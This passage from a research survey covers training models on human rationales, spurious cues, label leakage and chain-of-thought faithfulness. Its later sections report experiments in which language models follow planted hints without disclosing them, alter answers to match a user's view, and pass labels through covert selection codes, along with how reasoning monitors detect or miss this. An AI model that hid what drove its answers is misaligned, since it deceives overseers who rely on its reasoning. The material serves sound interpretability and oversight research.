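Chen and colleagues summarize their results by saying that models with an extractor often lost less than 10%, while ordinary models lost 11–27%. Some individual results fall outside those ranges. On beer reviews, for example, ordinary BERT lost 34 points and the extractor models lost about 6.

Training the extractor on human highlights made the drops 3 to 9 points larger, because the highlights raised accuracy on clean text but barely changed the scores on text with distractors.

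On MultiRC, highlights made the extractor better at finding the evidence. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and extra sentences, rose from 15.8 to 36.1. But the share of distractors it selected also rose, from 35.8% to 58.7%. A likely reason is that in the training passages, a sentence that answers the question usually also shares words with it. As with labels, more than one rule may fit the highlights, so an extractor can match them well by looking for shared words. It would then mistake a distractor built from the question's own words for strong evidence.

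Chen and colleagues next inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage as distractors and penalised the extractor for selecting them. The table shows what the extractor selected on FEVER when the passage began with a distractor.

| Selected by the extractor | No human highlights | Human highlights | Human highlights and training to ignore inserted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 31.8% | 11.3% | 63.5% |
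| Evidence and distractor | 34.3% | 76.7% | 25.4% |
| Distractor only | 22.0% | 11.5% | 4.2% |
| Neither | 12.0% | 0.4% | 6.8% |

With highlights alone, the extractor found the evidence in 88% of cases and selected the distractor just as often. The predictor was right 92.4% of the time when it saw only the evidence and 85.5% when it also saw the distractor. Training the extractor to ignore inserted Wikipedia sentences cut the drop on FEVER from 8.8 points to 3.9. This is encouraging because those sentences were unrelated to the passages and looked little like the test distractors. On MultiRC, the drop barely changed, from 5.0 points to 4.6.

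Selecting evidence generally helped, but not on hotel reviews, where one extractor model lost 35 points and another lost 43, compared with 20 for ordinary BERT. The reviews were about cleanliness, and when the added sentence described a car as "dirty" or "clean", the first of these models selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. With "old" or "new", it did so half the time. The distractor's position also mattered. On SQuAD, the extractor trained without highlights scored 72.1 when the distractor came last and 40.9 when it came first. Hiding unselected text helps only if the extractor can tell the distractor from evidence, and the extractor may itself have learned shortcuts.

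### Written explanations

A written explanation seldom mentions the cues a model should ignore, but writing one might still focus the model on the text's meaning. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, chose training examples so that an irrelevant feature perfectly predicted the label. In one set, all the inputs with one label were long and all those with the other were short. The other cues were a present-tense verb, a plural noun, and membership in a group of similar texts formed by a computer, which people would struggle to notice.

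They trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on 1,000 examples at a time, either with labels alone or with a human explanation before each label. The test data did not contain the planted link. The last two columns average the results across the four cues.

| Dataset | No cue, labels only | No cue, explanations | Planted cue, labels only | Planted cue, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK (checking claims) | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
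| e-SNLI | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| SBIC (offensive posts) | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% |
| ComVE (which sentence makes sense) | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% |

This is the best evidence that reasons can protect a model against a cue that nobody has identified. Most of the effect comes from the content of the explanations. When Ludan and colleagues replaced each explanation in CREAK and e-SNLI with one from another example with the same label, the average gain fell from 10.3 points to 2.9. They suggest that even irrelevant explanations may distract the model from the cue.

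However, in the one test that varied the cue's strength, explanations began to help only when the correlation between cue and label exceeded about 0.8. With planted cues, explanations raised the score of the largest version of GPT-3 by 6.9 points on average, but that of a 2.7-billion-parameter version by only 1.8. Without a planted cue, they lowered the smaller model's score by 13.2 points.

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) studied cues that were already in the data. In SNLI, the dataset for which annotators wrote the e-SNLI explanations, the word "sleeping" is much more common in contradictions, and sentence pairs that share many words are usually labeled "entailment". They built a hard test from examples where such cues point to the wrong answer, and trained six models with 140 to 774 million parameters to write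 an explanation after the label.

Explanations tended to help the BART and GPT-2 models when there was little training data. With 1,000 examples, they raised the larger BART model's accuracy on the hard SNLI test from 73.8% to about 75.9%, while explanations paired with the wrong examples lowered it to 71.3%. With more data, explanations made most of the models rely more on misleading cues. Results for T5 and on CommonsenseQA were mixed. Within each family, explanations generally helped the larger model more or hurt it less.

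The two studies' results may differ partly because of their training data. When a planted cue predicts every label, no training example counts against it, so only the explanations can steer the model toward other features. Natural data contain exceptions to such cues, and larger datasets contain more of them, so labels alone can gradually correct the model. This would explain why explanations stop helping as data grow, but not why they start to hurt. They may hurt because the model has to fit the extra text, though neither study establishes that. The studies also differed in model size and in whether the explanation came before or after the label.

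### New domains

Film reviewers, restaurant customers and people on social media express approval differently. A sentiment model trained on film reviews should cope better with other kinds of text if it has learned general signs of approval rather than quirks of film reviews. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, using Zaidan and colleagues' highlighted reviews and e-SNLI's highlighted sentence pairs. They tried both multi-task learning and an extractor with a predictor. The table gives results for ELECTRA, a pretrained transformer.

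| Test data | Labels only | Multi-task learning (labels and highlights) | Extractor and predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (source of the training data) | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Amazon product reviews | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
| Tweets | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| e-SNLI (source of the training data) | 96.0 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs from other sources) | 86.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |

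Highlights did not improve results on film reviews but improved them by up to 16 points on Yelp. Highlighting a quarter of the training reviews worked about as well as highlighting all of them. On sentence pairs, however, highlights made ELECTRA worse on both familiar and new data.

Katakkar and colleagues suggest that highlights identify a general rule for film reviews but not for sentence pairs. Annotators had highlighted only 21% of the distinct words in the film reviews at least once, compared with 80% in the sentence pairs. "Amazing" usually signals approval wherever it appears, but hardly any word signals contradiction by itself. The highlights may even have strengthened a misleading cue, the word overlap between the two sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, average overlap was 0.25 for entailments and 0.16 for contradictions. Among highlighted words alone, it was 0.30 and 0.09, so overlap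 was a stronger sign of entailment for a model that focused on the highlights.

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) got better results on sentence pairs by penalising differences between human highlights and what the model relied on. They tried 18 combinations of methods for measuring reliance and calculating the difference. The table compares one of the best with one of the worst, using accuracy for reviews and F1 for MNLI.

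| Training | Short film reviews (source of the training data) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | MNLI, after training on e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 46.2 |
| Attention matched to highlights, absolute differences | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 50.3 |
| Learned extractor, cross-entropy loss | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 40.9 |

All three models would look equally good to a developer who tested them only on short film reviews. The exact size of the extractor's losses is uncertain, because each figure averages three runs and the extractor's results varied widely between runs. The choice of method still matters a great deal, and ordinary test data may not help developers make it.

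Joshi and colleagues also replaced the individual highlights with published lists of words that express sentiment, marking every listed word as important. With one method that used gradients to measure reliance, the lists gave 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on long film reviews, almost the same as individual highlights. That supports Katakkar and colleagues' explanation, because word lists contain only general knowledge about which words matter. The lists did worse than individual highlights on artificial examples that test specific skills, such as handling negation, where a word's meaning depends on its context.

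### Cues that no reason mentions

Ludan and colleagues' detailed results show that explanations can protect unevenly against unidentified cues. On e-SNLI, when the planted cue was based on groups of similar texts, a model trained with explanations was as accurate as one trained with explanations and no planted cue. With sentence length as the cue, accuracy still fell by 13 points. On SBIC, a model trained with explanations and the length cue reached only 53.4% accuracy, not much better than guessing. The annotators had written their explanations without any of these cues in mind, so reading them would not have revealed which cues they would protect against.

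Negative feedback also has to identify the misleading cue. Ross, Peters and Marasović trained the larger BART model on 1,000 CommonsenseQA questions with explanations of why the other choices were wrong. One explanation was that a rug is a floor covering, not a pet shop. Accuracy on the hard test fell by 3.7 points, whereas explanations of why the right answer was right raised it by 2.2. The definition of a rug doesn't help the model work out which superficial pattern to ignore. Chen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, by contrast, gave the extractor direct examples of text to leave out.

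A step grader can mark a false statement like "there are 2 days in a day" as wrong. But if a model bases its answer on a misleading cue and then writes sound steps that never mention the cue, the grader will find no false step to mark. The robustness results therefore predict that grading reasoning will remove faults the grader can identify but won't reliably remove others.

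## Explanations that look right but do not reflect the decision

A model can label two sentences a contradiction because one contains the word "sleeping", then write an argument that closely matches a human one. Training on human reasons rewards the model for that match, even if the argument had nothing to do with its decision.

### Reading the label off the explanation

Camburu and colleagues gave annotators the label along with each sentence pair and set different highlighting rules for each label. Annotators had to highlight at least one word in the first sentence for entailment, and at least one word in each sentence for contradiction. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the second sentence. The rules were meant to make annotators think about the right relation, but they also tied the label to the position of the highlights. If nothing in the first sentence is highlighted,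 the label must be "neutral", whatever the sentences are about. This probably contributed to the near-perfect accuracy that Carton and colleagues got from these highlights.

The wording of the written explanations also gives away the label.

| Label | Human explanation | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it" | A implies B |
| Neutral | "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother" | A does not imply B |
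| Contradiction | "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed" | A implies B, so it is not C |

A simple rule sorts all three correctly. It outputs "neutral" if the explanation contains "does not imply", "contradiction" if it contains "so it is not", and "entailment" otherwise. The rule needs no knowledge of trucks, children or sticks, and it would label "Florp does not imply wug" as neutral.

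Camburu and colleagues had people rewrite the 11% of explanations in the dataset that closely followed a template, such as "Just because" one sentence "doesn't mean" the other. Even so, a network given only the explanation identified the label 96.8% of the time.

Some leakage is harmless, since a good reason often makes its conclusion obvious. But an explanation doesn't have to leak the label. "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and also why the same sentence contradicts "There is no person in the park". A reader would need to see the sentences as well as the explanation to work out the label.

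A model trained on leaky explanations can learn which phrases go with each label and fill the gaps with words from the input. It will then score well on BLEU, a common measure of how many phrases two texts share. Most of the explanations from Camburu and colleagues' label-first network were incorrect, yet they scored 22.4 against the human explanations, almost the same as the 22.5 that one human explanation scored against others.

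### Correcting for leakage

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, judged explanations by whether they helped an observer predict a model's answer, right or wrong, a property called simulatability. Their observer, or simulator, was a T5 model that predicted the answer from the input alone, the explanation alone, and both together.

If the simulator could predict the answer from the explanation alone, they counted the explanation as leaking. By that test, about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI and 85% of those in CoS-E leaked. They then measured how much the explanation improved prediction in the leaking and non-leaking groups separately, and averaged the two results:

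$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\Bigr), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input, $\hat{e}_i$ the explanation and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer. Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the simulator correctly predicts the model's answer from the information after the bar, and 0 otherwise. $k$ is 1 for leaking explanations and 0 for the rest, and $n_k$ is the number of explanations in group $k$.

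Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak.

| Group | Explanations | Correct from input alone | Correct with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 70% | 100% | +30 |
| Not leaking | 10 | 60% | 40% | −20 |
| All | 100 | 69% | 94% | +25 |

Without the correction, the explanations seem to improve the simulator's accuracy by 25 points. The LAS score is only 5 because the ten explanations that didn't give away the answer made the simulator less accurate, and as a group they count as much as the other 90.

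Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those from four T5 designs. These are the results on SNLI.

| Source of the explanations | BLEU | Simulator accuracy | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 98.4% | 4.3 |
| Separate tasks, explanation written without the label | 19.5 | 93.7% | −15.8 |
| Separate tasks, explanation written for the predicted label | 19.4 | 99.97% | 4.3 |
| Explanation first, then the label | 20.0 | 93.9% | 0.6 |
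| An explanation for every possible label, then a choice | 20.9 | 99.8% | 6.7 |

The four designs score within 1.5 points of each other on BLEU, but their LAS scores span more than 22 points, so resemblance to human explanations was a poor guide to what an observer could learn from them. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that this resemblance was also a poor guide to whether explanations helped people answer questions.

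LAS does not fully measure faithfulness either. Models that wrote explanations to support a given label scored higher than models that wrote them without one, but an explanation can help an observer predict a label without describing how the model chose it. The correction for leakage is also incomplete because the simulator can still get the answer directly from the explanations in the leaking group.

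Hase and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate explanations on a five-point scale. The strongest predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, while LAS had no clear relation to the ratings. A grader trained on such ratings would therefore learn to reward explanations that give away the answer.

### An extractor that signals the answer

This problem can still occur with an extractor and predictor. The predictor gets only the selected words and has to use them, but the extractor gets the whole text, so it can work out the answer itself and pass it on through its choice of words.

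*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes an extractor that selects the first word of a negative text and the last word of a positive one. From "The plot never drags", it would select "drags", and the predictor would correctly answer "positive" because it had learned that selecting the last word signals a positive text. A person shown "drags" as the evidence would expect the text to be negative. The usual penalty on length doesn't prevent this, since a one-word selection is already as short as possible.

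Something similar happened with a real review that said a beer looked "pretty gross". One system predicted the label first and then used it to choose the evidence, selecting a full stop followed by "looks", and the word "no" twice. Such a code is easier to learn when the extractor already has the label, because it only has to pass the label on.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case in which a system classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy when its predictor saw only one pixel of each image. The extractor, which chooses the pixel, can assign a pixel position to each of the ten digits and reveal the position that stands for the right answer. The paper also proves that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many input features as labels, the best strategy under a length penalty selects at most one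 feature.

The extractor can also leave out something that influenced the decision. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain who have had a blood test for heart injury. Heart imaging may best predict whether a patient will die if the test is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal. An extractor can use the blood test to decide which scan to show the predictor, then omit the test. The scan is relevant evidence, but a doctor reading the explanation would not learn that the blood test mattered.

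Training a new predictor on the selected evidence does not expose the code, because the new predictor can learn it too. Jethani and colleagues instead trained an evaluator on randomly selected parts of the input. This evaluator does not learn the extractor's code, so it predicts poorly when the selection contains a code but no evidence. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network that predicts the label from the words left out, and penalises the extractor when that network succeeds. This pushes the extractor to include the real evidence.

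Extractors can also choose words badly without passing the predictor a code. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes how a predictor trained on a poor selection of words learns to rely on them and predicts poorly from better ones, so training does not push the extractor to change its selection.

Training an extractor to match human highlights should discourage it from signalling the label through punctuation or position, since such selections would match the highlights badly. This cannot help when the highlights themselves encode the label. In e-SNLI, the highlights leave the first sentence unmarked whenever the label is "neutral", so an extractor that imitates them well has to work out the label before choosing the evidence.

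### Explanations written after the decision

A model that gives its label first doesn't need a code, because its explanation can't affect the label. *Rationalization* (2017) deliberately trained a network to explain an agent's actions after the fact, as a person controlling the agent might, in the hope that people would find such explanations easier to understand and more satisfying. It accepted that the explanations need not reflect how the agent decided.

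Human judges can confirm that training on human highlights works as intended, but not that the resulting explanations are faithful. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, trained two neural networks on Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews. Both networks gave each sentence a weight and classified the review from the weighted sentences. One learned the weights from human highlights, and the other from the labels alone. Accuracy was 90.0% with highlights and 88.5% without, a difference of three reviews out of 200.

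For each of the 166 reviews that both networks classified correctly, crowdworkers saw two copies, each with one network's three highest-weighted sentences highlighted. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the classification.

| Better support for the classification | Share of reviews |
|---|---|
| Network trained on highlights | 43.5% |
| Network trained on labels alone | 20.5% |
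| Equal | 36.1% |

The network trained on labels alone often picked sentences about the plot, while the one also trained on human highlights picked opinions such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking". So training on human highlights improved explanations as people judge them.

The crowdworkers were judging plausibility, though. They knew the classification and had to say which sentences supported it. They could have given the same answers if a different model had classified the review. Strout and colleagues did not check whether removing the chosen sentences changed the classification. The weights did affect each network's answer, so the sentences had some relevance, but the crowdworkers' preferences don't show how much.

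When both networks misclassified a review, the one trained on highlights tended to pick sentences that supported the wrong label, while the other more often picked sentences that supported the right one, which could have alerted a reader to the mistake. Strout and colleagues caution that there were too few cases for a firm conclusion. If the pattern is real, more convincing explanations could make errors harder to notice.

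### Hints that change a model's answer

Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the answer may already be determined before the reasoning begins. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* calls this post-hoc reasoning.

Researchers often look for these explanations by adding a hint to the question. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question, then switches to B when the researcher asks again and adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the reasoning argues for B without mentioning the professor, it has left out something that probably changed the answer. If 30 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of those cases, the disclosure rate is 40%.

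*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that misleading features, such as an expert's supposed opinion, changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. That study predated models trained specifically to reason at length. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested two such models with six kinds of hint. By Young's account, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reinforcement learning on outcomes raised disclosure a little, but the improvement soon levelled off.

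Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, which produced 10,276 switches to the hinted answer. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and averaged 69.7%. They had little relation to model size but varied with the kind of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Switches disclosed |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| A professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
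| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access had revealed this answer | 79.4% |

The models disclosed hints that involved breaking rules more often than they disclosed social pressure. This is somewhat reassuring for detecting misconduct, but less so for detecting flattery or bias. A rougher keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so people who read only the answers would miss most of these references.

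These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure disclosure. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of its switches in Young's study, nearly twice the earlier figure, but Young's hints were more explicit, and the language model that judged the reasoning may have used a looser standard. *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* (Redwood Research, 2026) also found much higher disclosure for DeepSeek-R1 when a recent Claude model was the judge, but a figure close to the original when an older Claude model judged the same reasoning. It is therefore hard to tell from the published rates whether models have become more faithful.

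Redwood tested 30 models, including ten from Anthropic, and all still followed some hints. All 30 disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 points. Some of that gap arose because models sometimes reached the correct answer on their own at a second attempt, and removing questions where that could happen reduced the gap to 19 points. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often but rarely mentioned them, although Redwood could read only summaries of their reasoning.

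Leaving out a hint does not make the whole chain of thought unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that text can never describe everything a network does, so the reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They took chains of thought that did not mention a hint and replaced them with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so some of the reasoning affected the answers even though it left out the hint.

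When the reasoning was sampled 16 times with the professor hint, one small Gemma model had a roughly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once. For two Llama models, the chance stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in metadata or visual markers, more attempts barely raised the chance of a mention. These results support the distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning, but a monitor that reads only one chain of thought will miss a hint that chain omits, whether the reasoning is incomplete or unfaithful.

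A model's explanation of its answer can also leave out the influence of its own reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted new reasoning into models' chains of thought. The inserted text reliably changed their answers, but the models seldom mentioned it when asked to explain those answers.

### Judging reasoning by what it predicts

Hint experiments test for one omission at a time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a broader test based on the one by Hase and colleagues. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted, with and without the explanation, how the first model would answer for a slightly different patient. Leakage is less of a problem in this test because an explanation that gives away the first answer does not automatically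 reveal the second.

They measured the share of prediction errors that explanations removed:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Across 18 models, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of errors. Raising accuracy from 80% to 84%, for example, removes 20% of errors. A model's own explanations were more useful than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones, so they contain some information about the model's decisions that an outsider could not supply.

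But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, a car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to keep going and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve, so the principle, though reasonable, did not describe how the model was choosing.

Developers can also directly train models to write reasoning that helps observers predict their answers. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded reasoning that let an observer predict what the model would answer if a hint were removed. When the reasoning failed this test, the model rewrote it to state the hint's influence and then trained on the new version. On SNLI, the share of hint-influenced answers that a monitor detected rose from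 12% to 87%, with fewer than 3% false alarms.

The training did not stop the model from following hints. When asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, one trained model argued that it was, noted that the user disagreed, and said it would change its answer to match the user's. This is poor moral reasoning but a more faithful account of the decision. A grader looking for good arguments might have preferred the original model's response, which defended the same final answer without mentioning the user's opinion.

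The improvement extended to new hints of a similar kind, but much less to hints that argued against an answer. A score combining detections and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Predictions about more varied changes to the question improved by only about two points. So rewarding faithfulness can work better than asking for it, but the benefit may be limited to influences like those in the training data.

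### When the answer depends on the text

A model can follow a professor's suggested answer without working anything out. *LLM CoTs Remain Monitorable* explains that Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish such cases, where the reasoning can be a rationalisation, from problems where the model has to use the text for computation. According to *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), they found that a chain of thought is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task.

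*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) makes a similar case. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. METR found that when a model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, the chain of thought almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used the clue.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied when models settle on an answer. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the final answer from a model's internal activity at different points in its reasoning. They also used a second language model to detect, from the text so far, whether the first had reached an answer. They then compared how quickly the probe and the second model became more accurate. A difference near zero means that the answer becomes clear in the text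 at about the same rate as in the model's internal activity.

| Model | MMLU (mostly recall) | GPQA-Diamond (difficult science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the easier questions, the probe could often identify the final answer near the start, while the text continued as if the model were still deciding. On the harder ones, the text and the internal activity progressed more closely together, especially for DeepSeek-R1. In smaller models, the probe generally needed more of the reasoning to identify the answer, even on the easier questions. One model may therefore use the text to work out its answer, while another may write the same text after it has already settled on one. These results agree with Jia and Mu's finding that models were more likely to follow an altered step on tasks they found harder.

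Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, it may not mention everything that influenced the answer. It could write out a long calculation because it needs the intermediate results, while a hint about which method to try influences it without being written down. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that a model's need for written reasoning does not guarantee that monitoring will succeed.

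The evidence on explanations therefore predicts that rewarding a model for writing what looks like good reasoning will first make its reasoning more plausible. This reward will make the reasoning more faithful only where the model's answer depends on what it writes.

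## Annotation time, cost and disagreement

Collecting reasons takes time that annotators could spend labelling more examples. People who agree on a label often give different reasons for it, so it is unclear what a model should learn from them. Process supervision has both problems, because a person or a program must decide which steps are right.

### The extra time

Zaidan and colleagues timed two members of the research team (AX and AY) and two paid students (A1 and A2) as each worked through 150 film reviews. For 50 reviews they only chose a label, for another 50 they highlighted evidence for a label they already knew, and for the remaining 50 they did both. The table gives seconds per kilobyte of text. An average review was about four kilobytes long.

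| Annotator | Highlights per review | Label only | Label and highlights | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5.0 | 15 | 24 | 1.6 times |
| A2 | 10.1 | 7 | 30 | 4.5 times |
| AX | 6.5 | 9 | 17 | 1.9 times |
| AY | 11.4 | 25 | 61 | 2.4 times |

Highlighting roughly doubled the time for three of the four annotators. A2's ratio is high mainly because A2 took only about 28 seconds to label a review without highlights. With highlights, A2 was still twice as fast as AY.

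Zaidan and colleagues explain the modest overhead by noting that annotators must read a review and notice some evidence before they can label it, so highlighting mostly records what they have already found. All four annotators took less time to label and highlight together than to do the two tasks separately, although one of them, AY, saved very little. The researchers also considered film reviews close to the worst case for overhead, because each review needs only one simple label but contains many phrases worth marking.

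A larger study, *Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022), found a similar increase in annotation time. In it, 332 people labelled the same ten film reviews under various conditions. Labelling with highlights took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone, and people who also highlighted evidence for the opposite label took about 3.8 times as long.

Rationales added almost no time on another task, judging whether web pages were relevant to a search. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) gave this task to workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. One version also asked them to copy two or three sentences from the page to support their judgment. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with a rationale and 27 without. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues,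 2020), a longer account of the experiment, describes labelling as a search for evidence, which would explain why reporting the evidence adds so little time.

The comparison is somewhat too favorable to rationales. Only 8% of the workers were experienced, though they did about half the work, and on their early tasks they were slower when they had to give a rationale. They also copied one passage per page, while the film annotators marked between five and eleven phrases per review.

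But asking for a rationale improved the labels, even when McDonnell and colleagues ignored the text workers had copied as their rationales. A single worker's judgment matched the official one 80% of the time with a rationale and 65% without. The researchers suggest that having to justify an answer encourages thought and makes cheating harder. Combining three judgments with rationales gave nearly 90% accuracy, while combining five without them gave 86%. At the five cents they paid per judgment, the more accurate label cost 15 cents instead of 25. Asking for rationales can therefore save money even if no model is trained on them, at least with unscreened workers. Zaidan and colleagues' annotators already chose the right label 92–97% of the time, so they had less room to improve.

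Experienced workers paid five cents a judgment earned about $6 an hour. By 2021, Sullivan and colleagues were paying $10 for a session of ten reviews that took about 33 minutes, or roughly $18 an hour.

### Highlights or more labels

Suppose that labelling one review costs one unit of time, and that labelling and highlighting it costs $r$ units. The cost of a training set is then

$$\text{cost} = n_{\text{label only}} + r\,n_{\text{highlighted}}$$

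The table applies this to Zaidan and colleagues' accuracy results, with ratios of 2 for their typical annotator, 2.5 from Sullivan and colleagues, and 4.5 for A2.

| Training set | Accuracy | Cost at $r = 2$ | Cost at $r = 2.5$ | Cost at $r = 4.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 reviews, labels only | 86.9% | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 800 reviews, half highlighted | 89.2% | 1,200 | 1,400 | 2,200 |
| 800 reviews, all highlighted | 89.3% | 1,600 | 2,000 | 3,600 |
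| 1,600 reviews, labels only | 88.5% | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

If highlighting doubles the time per review, labeling 800 reviews and highlighting half of them takes a quarter less time than labeling 1,600, and gives slightly better accuracy. With an annotator like A2, it takes over a third more time. The two options take the same time when $r$ is 3. Highlighting the other 400 reviews adds at least 400 units of time and almost no accuracy, so the number of examples highlighted can matter as much as the annotator's speed.

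These figures are only illustrative. The highlights that trained the classifier came from a fifth annotator, whom the researchers did not time. The difference between 89.2% and 88.5% is also small, equal to between one and two reviews in a test set of 200. Finally, the calculation assumes that someone has to pay for labels. In this dataset the labels were free because they came from the film reviewers' numerical ratings, so any time spent on highlights was extra.

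Zaidan and colleagues suspected that a "lazy annotator" might be the best value, because someone in a hurry would mark the most noticeable phrases and skip the rest. They could only simulate such an annotator by discarding highlights at random, which does not test whether the most noticeable phrases are the most useful.

Explanations probably compare less favourably with additional labels when the model is pretrained. Hase and Bansal found no reliable gain from explanations on real datasets, although more labels did help on TACRED. If explanations don't improve accuracy, they aren't worth paying for for that purpose, however quickly annotators produce them.

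### Same label, different evidence

Zaidan and colleagues counted two highlights as matching if they overlapped at all. Even by this generous standard, 40% to 80% of one person's highlights matched another's, depending on the pair. Depending on the annotator, 76% to 91% of highlights matched one from at least one of the other three people. The most thorough annotator, AY, marked most of what the others did, as well as many passages that a given colleague had left out.

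In four cases, annotators AX and AY marked overlapping phrases as evidence for opposite labels. One phrase began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". AX used it to support a positive label, and AY used it to support a negative one. AY's label was wrong, but the phrase contains both criticism and praise.

Sullivan and colleagues looked for the causes of such differences. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and about 0 when it is no better than chance. Alpha for labels was 1 on six of the ten reviews and at least 0.8 on the others, but alpha for highlights was only about 0.3, even among people who had the same instructions and interface.

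It made little difference whether the instructions asked for "the most important" words or for all the relevant ones. The interface mattered much more. The median participant highlighted 14.2% of the text when people could drag the cursor across several words at once, and 5.7% when they had to click each word separately. In a review that called a film the "worst movie I have seen", half of the 18 people who could drag selected the whole phrase, compared with three of the 18 who could not. Nearly everyone in both groups selected "worst".

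These people seem to have had the same reason, but their annotations would give a model different training signals. A loss that treats every unmarked word as irrelevant would train the model to ignore "movie I have seen" in some cases and rely on it in others. So part of the disagreement between human rationales comes from how researchers collect them.

Word selections are much more consistent between large groups of annotators than between small ones. Sullivan and colleagues compared how often people selected each word under different instructions. With three randomly chosen people per group, the correlation was about 0.6, while with 18 it was above 0.9. Almost everyone selected the same few words, but people in any group differed on many others. Three annotators are too few to reliably measure how often people select those other words.

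Annotators also sometimes use the same word as evidence for opposite sides. When Sullivan and colleagues asked participants to highlight evidence for both sides, over 70% of participants in two of the three groups chose the same word for both at least once. For example, people marked "not very interesting" as criticism and then "interesting" by itself as praise. A list of important words cannot show which side the annotator meant each word to support.

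### When the label is in dispute

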